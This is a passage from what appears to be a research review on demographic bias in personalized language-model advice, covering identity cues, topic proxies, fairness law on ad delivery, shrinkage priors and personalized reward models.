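Fang and colleagues also mark some tiny differences as statistically significant. One is about half a percentage point, or roughly five of the 990 combinations of profile and question. The large drops deserve much more weight than the number of models with a significant difference.

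A second set of profiles combined gender, age, religion and ethnicity, and the models showed no common bias across them. DeepSeek-R1 was more accurate for Christian users than for Muslim ones, while Qwen3 4B did especially well for Muslim and non-binary users. The paper describes the comparison group in two ways, which makes the effects of age and religion harder to interpret. When users asked for advice about their own emotions, Claude 3.7 gave women and non-binary people answers that experts had ranked lower than those it gave men.

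Additional training reduced the gap between advantaged and disadvantaged users. The researchers fine-tuned two small models on 500 pairs of answers, rewarding correct answers that treated the user's profile as irrelevant. In Qwen-3-1.7B, the gap shrank from 1.7 to 0.4 points. In Gemma-2-2B, advantaged users went from 5.5 points ahead to 2.3 points behind. Both models also became worse at following instructions.

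### One model, several conclusions

These studies used different cues, and the choice of cue can reverse the result. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) reused Kearney and colleagues' questions with seven other models. When the prompt stated the user's age, the models recommended medical care to older users over 10 percentage points more often and suggested salaries up to $5,000 higher for them. In the earlier study, which relied on conversations, older users got less encouragement to see a doctor and lower salary suggestions. The two studies also used different models, but Weeber and colleagues found that older users got more medical recommendations and higher salaries only when the prompt stated their age.

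The researchers tested six cues on 24 combinations of a task and a demographic attribute. Names in the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a chat) produced significant group differences in one combination, explicit statements in the user's message in 20, and human conversation histories in nine. An auditor could therefore find almost no bias or bias almost everywhere, depending on which cue they tested. The conversation results are tentative because each group was represented by only five conversations, and the researchers didn't control their topics.

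Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, examined the direction of the differences more closely. They used 14.8 million prompts about healthcare, salaries and legal problems to compare names, dialect, explicit statements and conversation histories. For each question, they calculated how far the cue shifted the answer from the one the model gave without a cue:

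$$\Delta_{q,g,c} = y_{q,g,c} - y_{q,0},$$

where $q$ is the question, $g$ the group and $c$ the cue. They then checked whether different cues for the same group shifted the same answers in the same direction.

Shifts for the same racial group agreed only moderately across different types of cue, with an average correlation of about 0.66. Shifts for Black and White users under the same cue had a correlation of about 0.98, so the type of cue (a name or a conversation) mattered more than whether it suggested a Black or a White user. In one set of repeated tests, GPT-5.2's average salary recommendation ranged from about $81,700 to $93,600 across cue conditions.

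Weeber and colleagues reported much higher correlations between cues, from 0.91 to 0.96. They compared the answers themselves, which vary greatly from question to question whatever the cue. Tonneau and colleagues removed most of that variation by subtracting the answer given without a cue, so their figures are a better measure of identity's effect.

In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at least two cues led to clearly opposite conclusions about which racial group the model favored. The same was true of gender. An auditor who used only one cue would have reached a different conclusion from the majority of cues 32.4 percent of the time for race and 22.6 percent for gender. The majority isn't necessarily right, but this much disagreement makes a conclusion from a single cue unreliable.

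One reason is that some cues hardly reveal the group. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to infer users' race, it identified Black users from explicit statements 99.3 percent of the time. The rate was 9.7 percent from dialect, about 0.2 percent from conversation histories, and between 8.6 and 35.6 percent from names, depending on which list the names came from.

Dialect also changes a prompt's grammar and vocabulary, and a conversation history adds length and new subjects. OLMo 2 never inferred from dialect that a user was Black, but dialect changed its average answers by 4 to 8 percent, depending on the task. The prompt's reading level helped predict the answers in all nine combinations. Differences in answers between dialects, or between conversations on different topics, may therefore come from these changes in the text rather than from the identity it suggests.

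### What newer models respond to

In current models, a user's stated political identity can change answers far more than race or gender. Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, gave models short user biographies followed by survey questions on contentious topics. On a five-point scale, the gap between answers for liberal and conservative users was 0.61 points in Claude Haiku 5.5 and 0.68 in GPT-6 Luna. In the six open models tested, it ranged from 0.83 to 1.48. Race, gender, age and education had small, inconsistent effects.

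A political label is evidence about someone's opinions, but the model was giving its own answers, not predicting the user's. It may have just been agreeing with the user. If Denise calls herself conservative, the model might lean right even on an issue where she disagrees with most conservatives.

Wording that only implies a user's politics can also change the answer. In a separate test, the researchers swapped politically loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants", while keeping the underlying question the same. The swap reversed which side the answer supported in 16.9 percent of pairs for the open models and 4.2 percent for the closed ones. Loaded terms can also slightly change the meaning of a question, so not every reversal is a reaction to the user.

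*Remembered as Brief* also found only small effects of identity. Its researchers had predicted that a stored line about a user's background would make Gemini and DeepSeek omit decision-critical information at least 10 percentage points more often. The largest increase was 8 points, when Gemini's memory said that English was the user's second language. Stored preferences had a stronger effect.

Social class may matter more when the advice is about ambition. *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models* (2026) found that six models were less likely to associate low-income and working-class students with ambitious plans after high school, and gave more optimistic recommendations for affluent students. Small effects of race on answers to political survey questions therefore don't guarantee that background has little effect on college advice.

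### How to tell adaptation from stereotyping

Suppose a model recommends more historically Black colleges to Black students than to other students. Some Black students want those recommendations, while others get a worse list because the model assumed they did. Measuring the difference between groups doesn't distinguish these cases.

The effect of identity cues is easiest to judge on questions where the user's group can't matter, such as how Kevin feels about his promotion. If a user's profile makes the model's answer less accurate, the change is not useful adaptation. But someone has to check that the group really is irrelevant. Weeber and colleagues point out that extreme tiredness and nausea can be signs of a heart attack in many women, so giving everyone identical medical advice could be a mistake.

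Recommendations seldom have one right answer, so it matters what the user requested. Kantharuban and colleagues treat an explicit statement of race as a sign that the user wants the model to consider it. By that standard, GPT-4o's 21.6-point shift for Black users who stated their race is more defensible than its 7.2-point shift when race was only implied by association. But a user who writes "Keep in mind that I am Black" hasn't said how race should matter. One person may want Black neighbors, while another may be worried about discrimination by landlords. A model that sends both to the same few neighborhoods has stereotyped at least one of them.

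Researchers could also check whether the group difference shrinks as users reveal more about themselves. Suppose a model starts with group averages $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ for some preference and then learns $n$ facts about each of two users, one from each group. If the facts are the same for both users, the remaining difference between the model's estimates should be

$$\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{1+n\tau^2/\sigma^2}.$$

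Here $\tau^2$ is the variance of the preference within each group, and $\sigma^2$ is the noise in each fact. The formula assumes normal distributions and independent noise. In the earlier example, churchgoers and non-churchgoers differed by 5 points in how much they valued job security. If $\tau^2=\sigma^2$, four facts about each person should reduce that difference to 1 point. A larger difference would suggest that the model gives the group too much weight, unless group membership itself matters to the request.

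Samad and colleagues, by contrast, found that adding a buyer's preferences usually increased the number of models that steered people by race. The exception was a request focused on budget and commuting distance, which mostly produced no steering outside Houston. Words such as "safety" and "community" leave more room for a model to interpret them differently for Black and White buyers. However, the number of models with a significant effect is a crude measure and doesn't show how much the difference between groups grew in each model.

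None of these experiments measured whether real users preferred the adapted recommendations. A better test would show people two lists, one written using their group membership and one written without it, and have them choose blind. It would need to report individual choices as well as group averages. If 70 of 100 Black students preferred the list with more historically Black colleges, adapting would help most of them but give the other 30 the list they liked less. The experiment would show which users adapting leaves worse off, though not whether an assistant may make that trade without asking.

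## Can group differences return when no group is stated or inferred?

Group differences can return through proxies, such as Denise's conversation about elder care. The size of the effect depends on how much the proxy changes the model's response and how much more common the proxy is in one group than in another.

Let $z$ be a feature of the conversation, such as its topic, and let $f(z)$ be the model's average answer when the feature has that value. If nothing else about the user affects the answer, the average for group $A$ is $\sum_z f(z)P(z\mid A)$, and the gap between groups $A$ and $B$ is

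$$\sum_z f(z)\,[P(z\mid A)-P(z\mid B)].$$

In an invented example, a model recommends salaries that are $1,000 lower to users who have had a conversation about job search. Thirty percent of younger users and 10 percent of older users have had one. This lowers the average recommendation by $300 for younger users and $100 for older users, a gap of $200, although the model hasn't estimated anyone's age. The gap is a difference between averages, and each user's recommendation falls by either $1,000 or nothing.

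The gap also can't exceed the difference between the highest and lowest $f(z)$, multiplied by the share of one group that would have to change topics to match the other. In the example, this limit is 20 percent of $1,000. Large differences between conversations can therefore produce only small differences between groups.

### Small gaps between groups, large ones between people

Kearney and colleagues attributed differences in advice to models' hidden inferences about identity. Neplenbroek and colleagues tested that explanation in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*. They reused PRISM, the same collection of 8,011 conversations in which people from 75 countries talked to chatbots about their values, a controversial topic or whatever they liked. They added 26,521 English conversations from the Community Alignment dataset, whose 1,220 participants live in India and the United States.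 About three quarters of the added conversations began with one of 560 ready-made prompts, such as a request for popular cafes in Pondicherry.

After each conversation, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3.6 27B answered 50 questions on each of five subjects: salaries, medicine, law, government benefits and politics. The questions came from the earlier study, which measured shifts in the probability of "yes". Neplenbroek and colleagues instead recorded the models' answers, so shifts too small to change an answer did not count.

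Groups differed significantly in 136 of 240 combinations of model, dataset, subject and demographic attribute. In those combinations, the salary gap between the two groups furthest apart averaged $342 and never exceeded $883. On the other subjects, the average gap ranged from 0.7 percentage points for law to 2.2 for benefits. The largest gap was 4.9 points, or about two questions in 50. By contrast, two individual conversations could lead to salaries up to $20,000 apart, or to yes-or-no answers that differed by 50 percentage points.

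### Could the models tell who was talking?

The researchers asked a larger model, Kimi K2.6, to guess seven attributes of each PRISM user. It answered for 7,481 conversations and refused the rest, which were mostly about controversial topics. The scores below are micro-averaged $F_1$, which equals the percentage of correct guesses when there is one guess per person.

| Attribute | Kimi K2.6 | Always guessing the largest group |
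|---|---|---|
| English proficiency | 70.4 | 58.9 |
| Gender | 58.6 | 49.8 |
| Ethnicity | 68.4 | 73.2 |
| Religion | 58.8 | 59.9 |
| Marital status | 58.3 | 59.3 |
| Age | 50.5 | 52.8 |
| Education | 33.0 | 59.7 |

Kimi never guessed that anyone was 55 or older. As with the surprisal test, though, counting guesses can miss smaller changes in a model's estimate. Kimi also ran with its reasoning mode off, so it may be able to guess better than these results show.

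They also trained linear probes on Gemma and Llama. When a probe had to distinguish two equally common groups, the best scores were around 70, compared with about 50 for random guessing. These scores don't prove that the models infer demographics. If younger users talk about job search more often, a probe that detects job search will predict age better than chance, even if the model doesn't represent age.

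The study ran neither test on Qwen, whose answers differed between groups most often. Neither test covered income, although a model could infer wealth from luxury and budget travel, which were among the topics with the strongest effect on salary advice. So demographic inference looks like a poor explanation for most gaps in Llama and Gemma, but the study can't exclude it for Qwen or for social class.

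### How much does topic explain?

To compare possible causes, the researchers predicted the average answer after each conversation using penalized regressions, which shrink the coefficients of predictors that add little. The predictors included the user's demographics, the topic, and features of the text such as emotion, politeness, readability and length.

Conversation topics usually had the largest regression coefficients. The regression explained 78 percent of the variation in Llama's salary advice after the Community Alignment conversations. Conversations about luxury travel were associated with higher salaries, while those about budget travel and job search were associated with lower ones. Some other effects would be hard to predict. Models were more likely to recommend a doctor after a conversation about pets and less likely after one about managing relationships. Conversations about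 abortion made Gemma's legal answers more favorable to the user and Qwen's less favorable.

Qwen was again an exception. In its salary advice after PRISM conversations, the largest coefficient was $68 for a topic, $54 for a demographic attribute and $104 for a category of word use. Topic had almost no effect on its political answers after the same conversations.

The Community Alignment data are good evidence that topics cause changes in advice. The organizers assigned most opening prompts at random, so the differences in advice can't just reflect who would choose each topic. But random assignment also removes the correlation between topic and group, so these conversations provide little evidence about whether topics act as proxies for groups.

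PRISM participants chose what to talk about, and their choices differed by group. Younger, non-White and unmarried users talked more about job search, which helps explain why younger users got slightly lower salary recommendations. Women talked more about pets and managing relationships. Those two topics shift medical advice in opposite directions, so their effects on the gap between women and men would partly cancel.

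The researchers then ran the regressions with and without topic to see how much of the apparent influence of demographics topic could explain. Including topic reduced the influence of the median demographic feature by only 15 percent, averaged over 30 combinations of model, dataset and subject.

The reduction was also smaller in PRISM, where people chose their topics, than in Community Alignment, where most people didn't. It averaged about 9 percent in PRISM and 21 percent in Community Alignment, but we would expect the opposite if people's choice of topics acted as a proxy for their group. PRISM's topic labels may miss part of the proxy effect because they are much coarser, with 22 categories that leave out 30 percent of conversations. The larger reduction in Community Alignment may partly come from adding hundreds of predictors to a penalized regression.

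Group differences were significant in 56 percent of combinations in PRISM and 57 percent in Community Alignment. If the choice of topic caused most group differences, they should be rarer where the organizers assigned the topics. Community Alignment's larger sample complicates the comparison because it makes small differences easier to detect. Still, the study gives much stronger evidence that topic causes differences between conversations than that it causes differences between groups.

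### Same topic, different group

The researchers also compared pairs of PRISM users, who varied in whether they shared a topic and whether they shared a demographic group. The table gives the average difference between the salaries Gemma recommended to the two users in each pair.

| | Same group | Different groups |
|---|---|---|
| Same topic | $1,483 | $1,508 |
| Different topics | $1,677 | $1,681 |

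Among users from the same group, a different topic adds $194 to the difference. Among users with the same topic, a different group adds only $25. Topic seems to matter about eight times as much, but that exaggerates the contrast, because variation between individuals hides most of a gap between group averages. If the difference between two users' salaries is roughly normal with standard deviation $s$, a gap of $\delta$ between their groups' averages multiplies the average difference by about

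$$1+\frac{\delta^2}{2s^2}.$$

Here $s$ is about $1,860. An increase of $25 corresponds to a gap of about $340 between groups, and an increase of $194 corresponds to a gap of about $950 between topics. The $4 increase in the bottom row would correspond to a group gap of about $150. Topic still matters more, by a factor of perhaps three to six.

Two people from the same group who discuss the same broad topic still receive quite different salary advice ($1,483 in the top left cell), and an audit that only compares groups would miss this.

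### Telling the model to ignore user characteristics

A simple remedy is to instruct the model to be fair. Neplenbroek and colleagues gave Llama and Qwen a system prompt that asked the models to reflect on biases from "inferred or stated user characteristics" and not to favor or disfavor any group. They tested the prompt on PRISM conversations and the three subjects with the largest group differences.

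| Subject | Significant differences, before → after | Average gap between most distinct groups, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Politics | 16 → 9 | 0.72 → 0.60 points |
| Benefits | 15 → 14 | 2.16 → 2.42 points |
| Salary | 18 → 18 | $334 → $336 |

The instruction helped with political answers but not with salaries or benefits. A proxy effect would explain the failure, since a model can ignore a user's age and still suggest a lower salary because she mentioned looking for work. But models don't always follow instructions, so demographic inference could also be the cause. Telling the model to ignore the earlier conversation would test the proxy explanation more directly.

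### Facebook's audiences without demographics

Advertising platforms had the same problem before chatbots were common. Facebook's Lookalike Audiences tool took an advertiser's list of people and found other users who resembled them. In 2019, to settle a lawsuit by fair-housing groups, Facebook agreed to build a version for housing, credit and job ads that didn't use certain profile fields, including age, gender, religious and political views, and zip code.

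Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, gave both versions of the tool the same lists of voters. When the list contained only women, women made up 96.1 percent of the people who saw the ad through the original tool and 91.2 percent through the new one. The researchers also posed as an employer looking for people similar to its staff, using a list of Facebook employees. The new tool showed their job ad to an audience that was 88 percent male, compared with 54 percent for a list based on random phone numbers.

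Removing the gender field made little difference because the data about people's online behavior still separated men from women. The experiment can't show whether the algorithm in effect reconstructed gender from that behavior or just matched people with similar habits, because both would produce the same skewed audience.

A skew can also arise without any list. In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) ran Facebook job ads aimed at identical audiences. In the most extreme cases, ads for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90 percent male, and ads for supermarket cashier jobs reached an audience that was 85 percent female. The researchers attribute such skews largely to Facebook's predictions of who would find each ad relevant.

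Optimizing for engagement may have similar effects today. *Into the Unknown* (2026) reports that over 31 weeks, delivery of an ad campaign optimized for clicks consistently favored men, who also clicked more often. In a parallel campaign optimized for conversions, women converted slightly more often, but delivery didn't consistently favor them. Differences in response rates therefore probably don't fully explain who was shown the ads.

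### Equal treatment with unequal results

In the elder-care example, Denise and her brother get the same cautious career advice. On one view, the model treated them alike and didn't stereotype Denise, because it responded to what she said rather than applying a belief about women. Making the averages equal for men and women might also require giving the model each user's sex so that it could compensate, which would put the category back into the system.

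The opposing view is that the group difference has already returned, because women still get more cautious advice on average and bear the consequences whether or not the model represented their sex. Group membership may also have played a part even if the model made no guess about it. Perhaps the model learned to associate elder care with caution because the people who wrote about elder care were mostly women, and they were given cautious advice. The association could then have begun as a belief about women, even if the model now responds only to the topic. Nobody has tested this for the topics in the study by Neplenbroek and colleagues.

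In *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, Tschantz (2022) argues that the term has no single clear definition and separates several things people mean by it, including how well a feature predicts the group, whether the system uses the feature, whether outcomes differ by group, and whether the system uses the feature because it predicts the group. In the salary experiments, the models clearly respond to topic, but the differences between groups are small. Topic seems to predict most groups only weakly, and it is unknown whether the models respond to topic because it predicts the group. People who agree on these facts may still disagree about whether this is "proxy discrimination".

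European authorities have given weight to outcomes in cases about Facebook's job ads. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Facebook mainly showed "typically female professions" to women (Dotto, 2025, *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*). According to a summary by the claimants' law firm, outside research on the algorithm was enough to create a presumption of indirect discrimination, which Facebook's owner, Meta, failed to rebut (Prakken d'Oliveira, *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in prohibited indirect gender discrimination*). The institute also held that Meta must monitor its algorithm for stereotyping and counteract it. France's rights watchdog reached a similar conclusion in October 2025, but Meta rejected it (Reuters, 2025, *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against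 algorithm*).

These decisions are about ads, not chatbot advice. EU law also treats some proxies more strictly than others. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) argues that using a feature "inextricably linked" to a protected characteristic may count as direct discrimination, which a company generally can't justify. Talking about a job search is only loosely linked to age, so a gap like the one in the invented example would more likely raise a question of indirect discrimination, which a company may be able to justify.

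### When is a topic a good reason?

A dispute over admissions at Berkeley shows why the justification matters. The university admitted a smaller share of women than men overall, but women had applied to more competitive departments. After adjustment for department, women did slightly better than men. In *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017) call department choice a "resolving variable" if we accept its influence as non-discriminatory. A skeptic would object to any effect of gender on admission that doesn't pass through such a variable. What they call the benevolent view accepts effects of gender unless they pass through a feature that someone has identified as an improper proxy. Under either view, someone has to judge whether a feature's influence is acceptable, and statistics can't settle that.

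For a chatbot, that judgment depends on the question. Someone who has just asked how to remove a tick from her dog and now asks about a rash should probably be told to see a doctor sooner than other people. If women ask about dogs more often, they will get this advice sooner on average, and that gap is defensible. The salary questions are different because they already state the job, the location and the user's qualifications, so a conversation about a cheap vacation is no reason to recommend a lower salary to anyone. Treating everyone who mentions the topic equally is a weak defense, because the model makes the same mistake with all of them and some groups mention the topic more often.

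### What should an audit compare?

An auditor who cares about outcomes should collect ordinary conversations from each group and compare the average advice without adjusting for topic, because adjusting would remove the proxy effect. An auditor who cares about equal treatment should change only the identity cue, as in the tests with first names, but this kind of test won't detect a proxy effect even when the gap in everyday use is large.

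An audit can report both. If $f_A(z)$ and $f_B(z)$ are the average answers to each group on topic $z$, the total gap is exactly

$$\sum_z \bar f(z)\,[P(z\mid A)-P(z\mid B)]+\sum_z \bar P(z)\,[f_A(z)-f_B(z)],$$

where a bar means the average of the two groups' values. The first sum comes from differences in what people talk about, and the second from different answers on the same topic. Suppose the model in the salary example also gives younger users $50 less on every topic. The total gap is then $250, of which $200 comes from topics and $50 from different treatment within them. An auditor who matches users by topic will report $50, and one who compares everyday use will report $250.

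The split depends on how finely the auditor defines topics. If "job search" includes both teenagers looking for summer work and executives changing companies, an age gap within that category may still come from what users ask about rather than from their age. The second sum may therefore include differences that don't come from demographic inference.

Conversation logs alone may not settle the cause either. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that two systems can produce the same joint distribution of group, features, true outcomes and predictions even though only one of them discriminates in the skeptic's sense. An auditor who can query the model has an advantage, because she can change the topic herself and see what happens to the answer. Kilbertus and colleagues define the absence of proxy discrimination by a test of this kind. For a prediction $R$ and a proxy $P$, it requires

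$$\mathbb{P}(R\mid do(P=p))=\mathbb{P}(R\mid do(P=p'))$$

for every pair of values $p$ and $p'$. Someone still has to decide that the topic ought not to matter, but the test itself doesn't require anyone's demographics.

Deleting demographic fields from a user's profile settles neither dispute. It doesn't change which topics people raise or how the model responds to them, so both parts of the proxy formula stay the same. The model may also infer the group from the remaining text, so the deletion doesn't prove equal treatment. If the company deletes its only record of users' demographics, it can no longer measure the gap.

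For questions like the salary ones, a developer could reduce the proxy effect without knowing who belongs to which group. It could ask the same question after thousands of unrelated conversations and train the model until the recommended salary stops changing. This would narrow the gap between younger and older users and help the older user who lost $1,000 for mentioning a job search. The training would have to exclude cases like the tick and the rash, where the earlier conversation is a good reason to change the answer.

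## What does a personalized system assume when it knows little about a user?

The assistant has to guess whatever Denise's first message leaves out, such as how blunt she likes advice to be. It bases the guess on other people, either everyone in the training data or those the system treats as similar to her.

Statisticians face the same problem whenever they have many individuals and few measurements of each. Their usual answer is shrinkage, which pulls each person's own average toward a prior mean, the estimate they would use without any data about that person:

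$$\text{estimate} = w\,\bar{x} + (1-w)\,m, \qquad w = \frac{n\tau^2}{n\tau^2+\sigma^2}.$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the average of $n$ observations of the user, $m$ is the prior mean, $\tau^2$ is how much people's true preferences vary around $m$, and $\sigma^2$ is the noise in a single observation. If $\tau^2=1$ and $\sigma^2=4$, $w$ is 0.43 after three observations and 0.91 after forty. After three observations, then, other people supply more than half of the estimate. (The earlier formula for how fast a group difference should fade is $1-w$ times the gap between the groups' averages.)

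Ignoring data about other people would usually make the estimate worse. In this example, the plain average of three observations has an expected squared error of 1.33. Shrinking that average toward the right prior mean reduces the error to 0.57.

### Everyone's average or the group's?

In the formula, $m$ could be the average of all users or of a smaller group. Suppose a service's users rate how blunt they like advice to be, from 0 to 10. The 90% who don't go to church average 6 and the 10% who do average 4, so the average of all users is 5.8. With the same $\tau^2$ and $\sigma^2$ as before, the expected squared errors after three ratings are as follows.

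| Estimate built from | Non-churchgoers | Churchgoers |
|---|---|---|
| The user's three ratings alone | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Those ratings and the average of all users | 0.58 | 1.63 |
| Those ratings and the average of the user's group | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Using everyone's average pulls the minority toward the majority. A churchgoer whose true preference is 4, and whose ratings average exactly 4, gets an estimate of 5.0. A non-churchgoer at 6 gets 5.9. Churchgoers would be better off if the service didn't borrow at all, yet its average error over all users still falls by about half, so a developer who watches only that figure will see an improvement. (Strictly, preferences vary more across all users than within either group. Allowing for this raises $w$ to 0.50 and lowers the churchgoers' error to 1.38, which is still worse than not borrowing.)

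Using the group's average removes this disadvantage but creates another. Suppose Denise likes fairly blunt advice, and both her true preference and her ratings are 5.5. The service estimates 4.6 because other churchgoers like gentler advice. It would have estimated 5.7 if it had used the average of all users. The part of the estimate that comes from her group is a stereotype in the narrow sense, although her own ratings dilute it. About 18 percent of the churchgoers in this example are closer to the average of all users than to their group's average, and using the group's average makes their estimates less accurate.

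### How a reward model borrows

In language models, the borrowing is easiest to see in reward models, which score candidate answers. Developers train a reward model on pairs of answers where a person preferred one to the other, then use its scores to train an assistant or pick the best of several drafts. An ordinary reward model applies one standard to everyone. Personalized versions may learn a list of numbers for each user (a user embedding), sort users into clusters, or describe each user as a mixture of a few shared preference types.

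Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *P-GenRM*, combine a user's own choices with those of a cluster. Their method has five steps:

1. The model reads three of the user's past choices, each made up of a question, the answer the user preferred and the one they rejected.
2. It writes a description of what the user probably wants from the new question and turns this into weighted criteria. For one user who wanted music recommendations, helpfulness got 30 points, factual accuracy 20 and clarity 15.
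3. It scores the candidate answers by those criteria. Because three choices fit many descriptions, it can repeat the last two steps several times and average the scores.
4. It matches the user's description to the nearest of 50 clusters, which the researchers built in advance from other users' descriptions, and finds the most similar users there.
5. It scores the same answers using those users' past choices, averages these scores and adds them to the user's own average.

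The last step always gives the user and the similar users equal weight ($w = 0.5$), however consistent the user's choices have been. The model also applies a less visible prior when it writes its description, because three choices give it little information and it has to guess the rest.

The researchers tested the method on a selection of PRISM conversations, where random guessing would correctly predict 50 percent of users' choices. Scoring once from the user's own choices predicted 65.3 percent, and averaging 16 attempts predicted 66.7 percent. Adding eight similar users raised accuracy to 68.1 percent, but 32 attempts without them reached 67.7 percent, so most of the improvement came from repetition. Using only the eight similar users predicted just 57.7 percent, which suggests that people in the same cluster still want quite different things.

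Demographic details helped even less. Giving them to an unmodified Llama 3.1 8B raised its accuracy at predicting which answers PRISM users preferred from 52.0 to 53.0 percent. Giving it each user's past choices instead raised accuracy to 56.2 percent.

### When personalizing makes predictions worse

A personalized model with very little data about a user can do worse than one that treats everyone alike. Zhang and colleagues tested a personalized method on conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous models. The method predicted 59.8 percent of users' preferences from one past choice, 64.6 percent from two and 72.7 percent from three. An ordinary reward model with no information about the user predicted 67.2 percent. A system that weighted its evidence properly would fall back on the ordinary prediction when it had only one past choice, so the personalized model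 probably gave that choice too much weight. On the PRISM dataset, three older personalized reward models scored 57 to 58 percent, also below the ordinary model's 63.3 percent.

Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) describe the closest real counterpart to the shrinkage formula in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*. Their model represents each user's preferences as a direction shared by the whole population plus a personal deviation, and a penalty keeps the deviations small. They trained it on data from 140 people in the Community Alignment dataset. For 60 new people, they kept the shared direction and fitted only the deviation.

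| Choices available from each new user | Accuracy with the personal deviation (%) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 65.4 |
| 10 | 65.5 |
| 25 | 66.3 |
| 50 | 66.1 |

The shared direction alone was 66.6 percent accurate, and adding the personal part never improved on that. When the researchers planted opposing preferences in the PRISM data, accuracy rose from 54 to 83 percent, so the method can detect strong individual preferences. Real differences between users may be weaker than the planted ones, or the single reward model used to represent the answers numerically may not capture them. The P-GenRM results look better partly because that benchmark keeps only conversations in which personal taste seems to matter.

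Some earlier success also came from a formatting error. LoRe is a method that builds each user's preferences from a small shared set. Eldagla and colleagues found that its public code formatted preferred answers as plain text and rejected ones with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could pick the preferred answer by its punctuation. Once they corrected this, accuracy fell from about 98 to about 59 percent, no better than the reward model LoRe started from.

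### Who gets the worst predictions?

An average can hide the kind of harm that the invented service did to churchgoers. In *PAFO*, Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026) looked for such harm in reward models by simulating users with common and rare preferences. In the Personal-LLM dataset, they created 100 users and defined the minority as the 15 whose choices agreed least with the others'. In the DSP dataset, each of 500 users liked one of five styles of answer. Sixty percent liked one style, 25 percent liked another, and 5 percent liked each of the three minority styles. The table shows the percentage of choices that each model predicted correctly.

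| Model | Personal-LLM, minority | Personal-LLM, majority | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 56.7 | 87.9 | 31.5 | 78.8 |
| VPL (personalized) | 50.3 | 86.7 | 30.9 | 77.2 |
| GPO (personalized) | 34.0 | 88.8 | 33.7 | 78.2 |
| P-RLHF (personalized) | 70.3 | 89.3 | 69.7 | 78.4 |
| P-RLHF with extra weight on minority users | 73.3 | 90.1 | 72.7 | 76.4 |
| PAFO | 75.0 | 91.1 | 74.5 | 78.7 |

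On DSP, the first three models scored about 31 to 34 percent for minority users, compared with 50 percent for random guessing, so they usually picked the answer that these users liked less. Two of those models were personalized and still applied the majority's preferences, even though they had information about each user.

Zhao and colleagues blame the training objective, which adds up errors over all choices. A model can reduce the total most by getting the majority right, just as the invented service reduced its average error while serving the churchgoers worse. As a remedy, they first train a model on everyone, then train a separate copy further for each minority group. Finally, they train a single model to imitate whichever of these models specializes in the current user's group. Developers need group labels only during training.

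PAFO predicted minority users' choices best on both datasets. On Personal-LLM, it beat simply giving minority users more weight by only 1.7 points, or 5 choices out of 300. On DSP, the extra weight lowered accuracy for majority users by two points compared with plain P-RLHF, while PAFO did not lower it. A model trained further on minority data alone fell to 74.5 percent accuracy for the Personal-LLM majority but reached 86.7 percent for the minority, so PAFO achieves only part of the gain that specialization could offer minority users.

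All these users are simulated, and "minority" means those with rare preferences. One simulated minority user liked literary answers and preferred a poem about job hunting to a numbered list. People with these tastes could belong to any demographic group. The experiment shows that personalized models can neglect rare tastes, but it does not show that they neglect Black users or churchgoers.

### Are the clusters demographic groups?

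Nobody seems to have tested whether the clusters in personalized reward models match demographic groups. A cluster made up mostly of older women would bring back a group prior without naming the group. If the clusters cut across demographics, the model might instead predict Denise's preferences from those of secular men who like the same kinds of answers. Researchers could check this with PRISM, which records its participants' age, gender, religion and ethnicity.

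Accuracy by cluster doesn't show whether a personalized system serves some demographic groups worse, because a group's members could be scattered across many clusters and served badly in all of them. In *P-GenRM*, accuracy ranged from 58 to 75 percent across the 50 clusters, and small clusters did about as well as large ones on average. Half of the clusters had 105 or fewer test cases, so sampling noise alone would produce about as much variation. Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026), in *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, sorted 21 annotators into two learned clusters and gained about one point of accuracy or less. Neither paper compared its clusters with demographics.

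Research on annotation gives some reason to expect a poor match between demographic groups and groups of people who judge alike. *Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization* (2026) grouped annotators by how they labeled sexist posts. Among those who labeled English posts, cluster membership had no significant association with gender, age, ethnicity, education or country. *That is Unacceptable* (2025) sorted 57 annotators by their moral judgments and describes the clusters as evenly spread across genders and generations. However, 32 percent of the women and 20 percent of the men were in the smaller cluster, and the sample is too small to tell whether that difference is real. Testing one attribute at a time could also miss a cluster of, say, older religious women.

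### What models invent from three facts

Assumptions are easier to count in an assistant that writes about a user than in a reward model, because the assistant has to put them into words while the reward model only chooses between answers.

Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) tested this in *The Personalization Mirage* with a benchmark called MirageBench. They created 150 users and told 12 models three facts about each. One user, for example, is a software engineer, went rock climbing and has a cat. The models then did six tasks for every user, including writing a dating profile, choosing a birthday gift and describing the user's home. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, extracted 143,616 claims about the users and sorted them into four categories. The percentages are averages across the 12 models.

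| Category | Example | Share of claims (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded in the facts | He enjoys rock climbing | 25.9 |
| Reasonable inference | A user who was watching anime at 4 a.m. might be a night owl | 32.5 |
| Stereotype | A software engineer has a modern, functional apartment | 10.5 |
| Fabrication | He is looking for someone who shares his passion for adventure | 31.1 |

The rate of over-inference, which includes both stereotypes and fabrications, ranged from 35 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 49 percent for Qwen3-8B. A human annotator checked 400 claims and agreed with the judge 95 percent of the time on whether each was over-inference.

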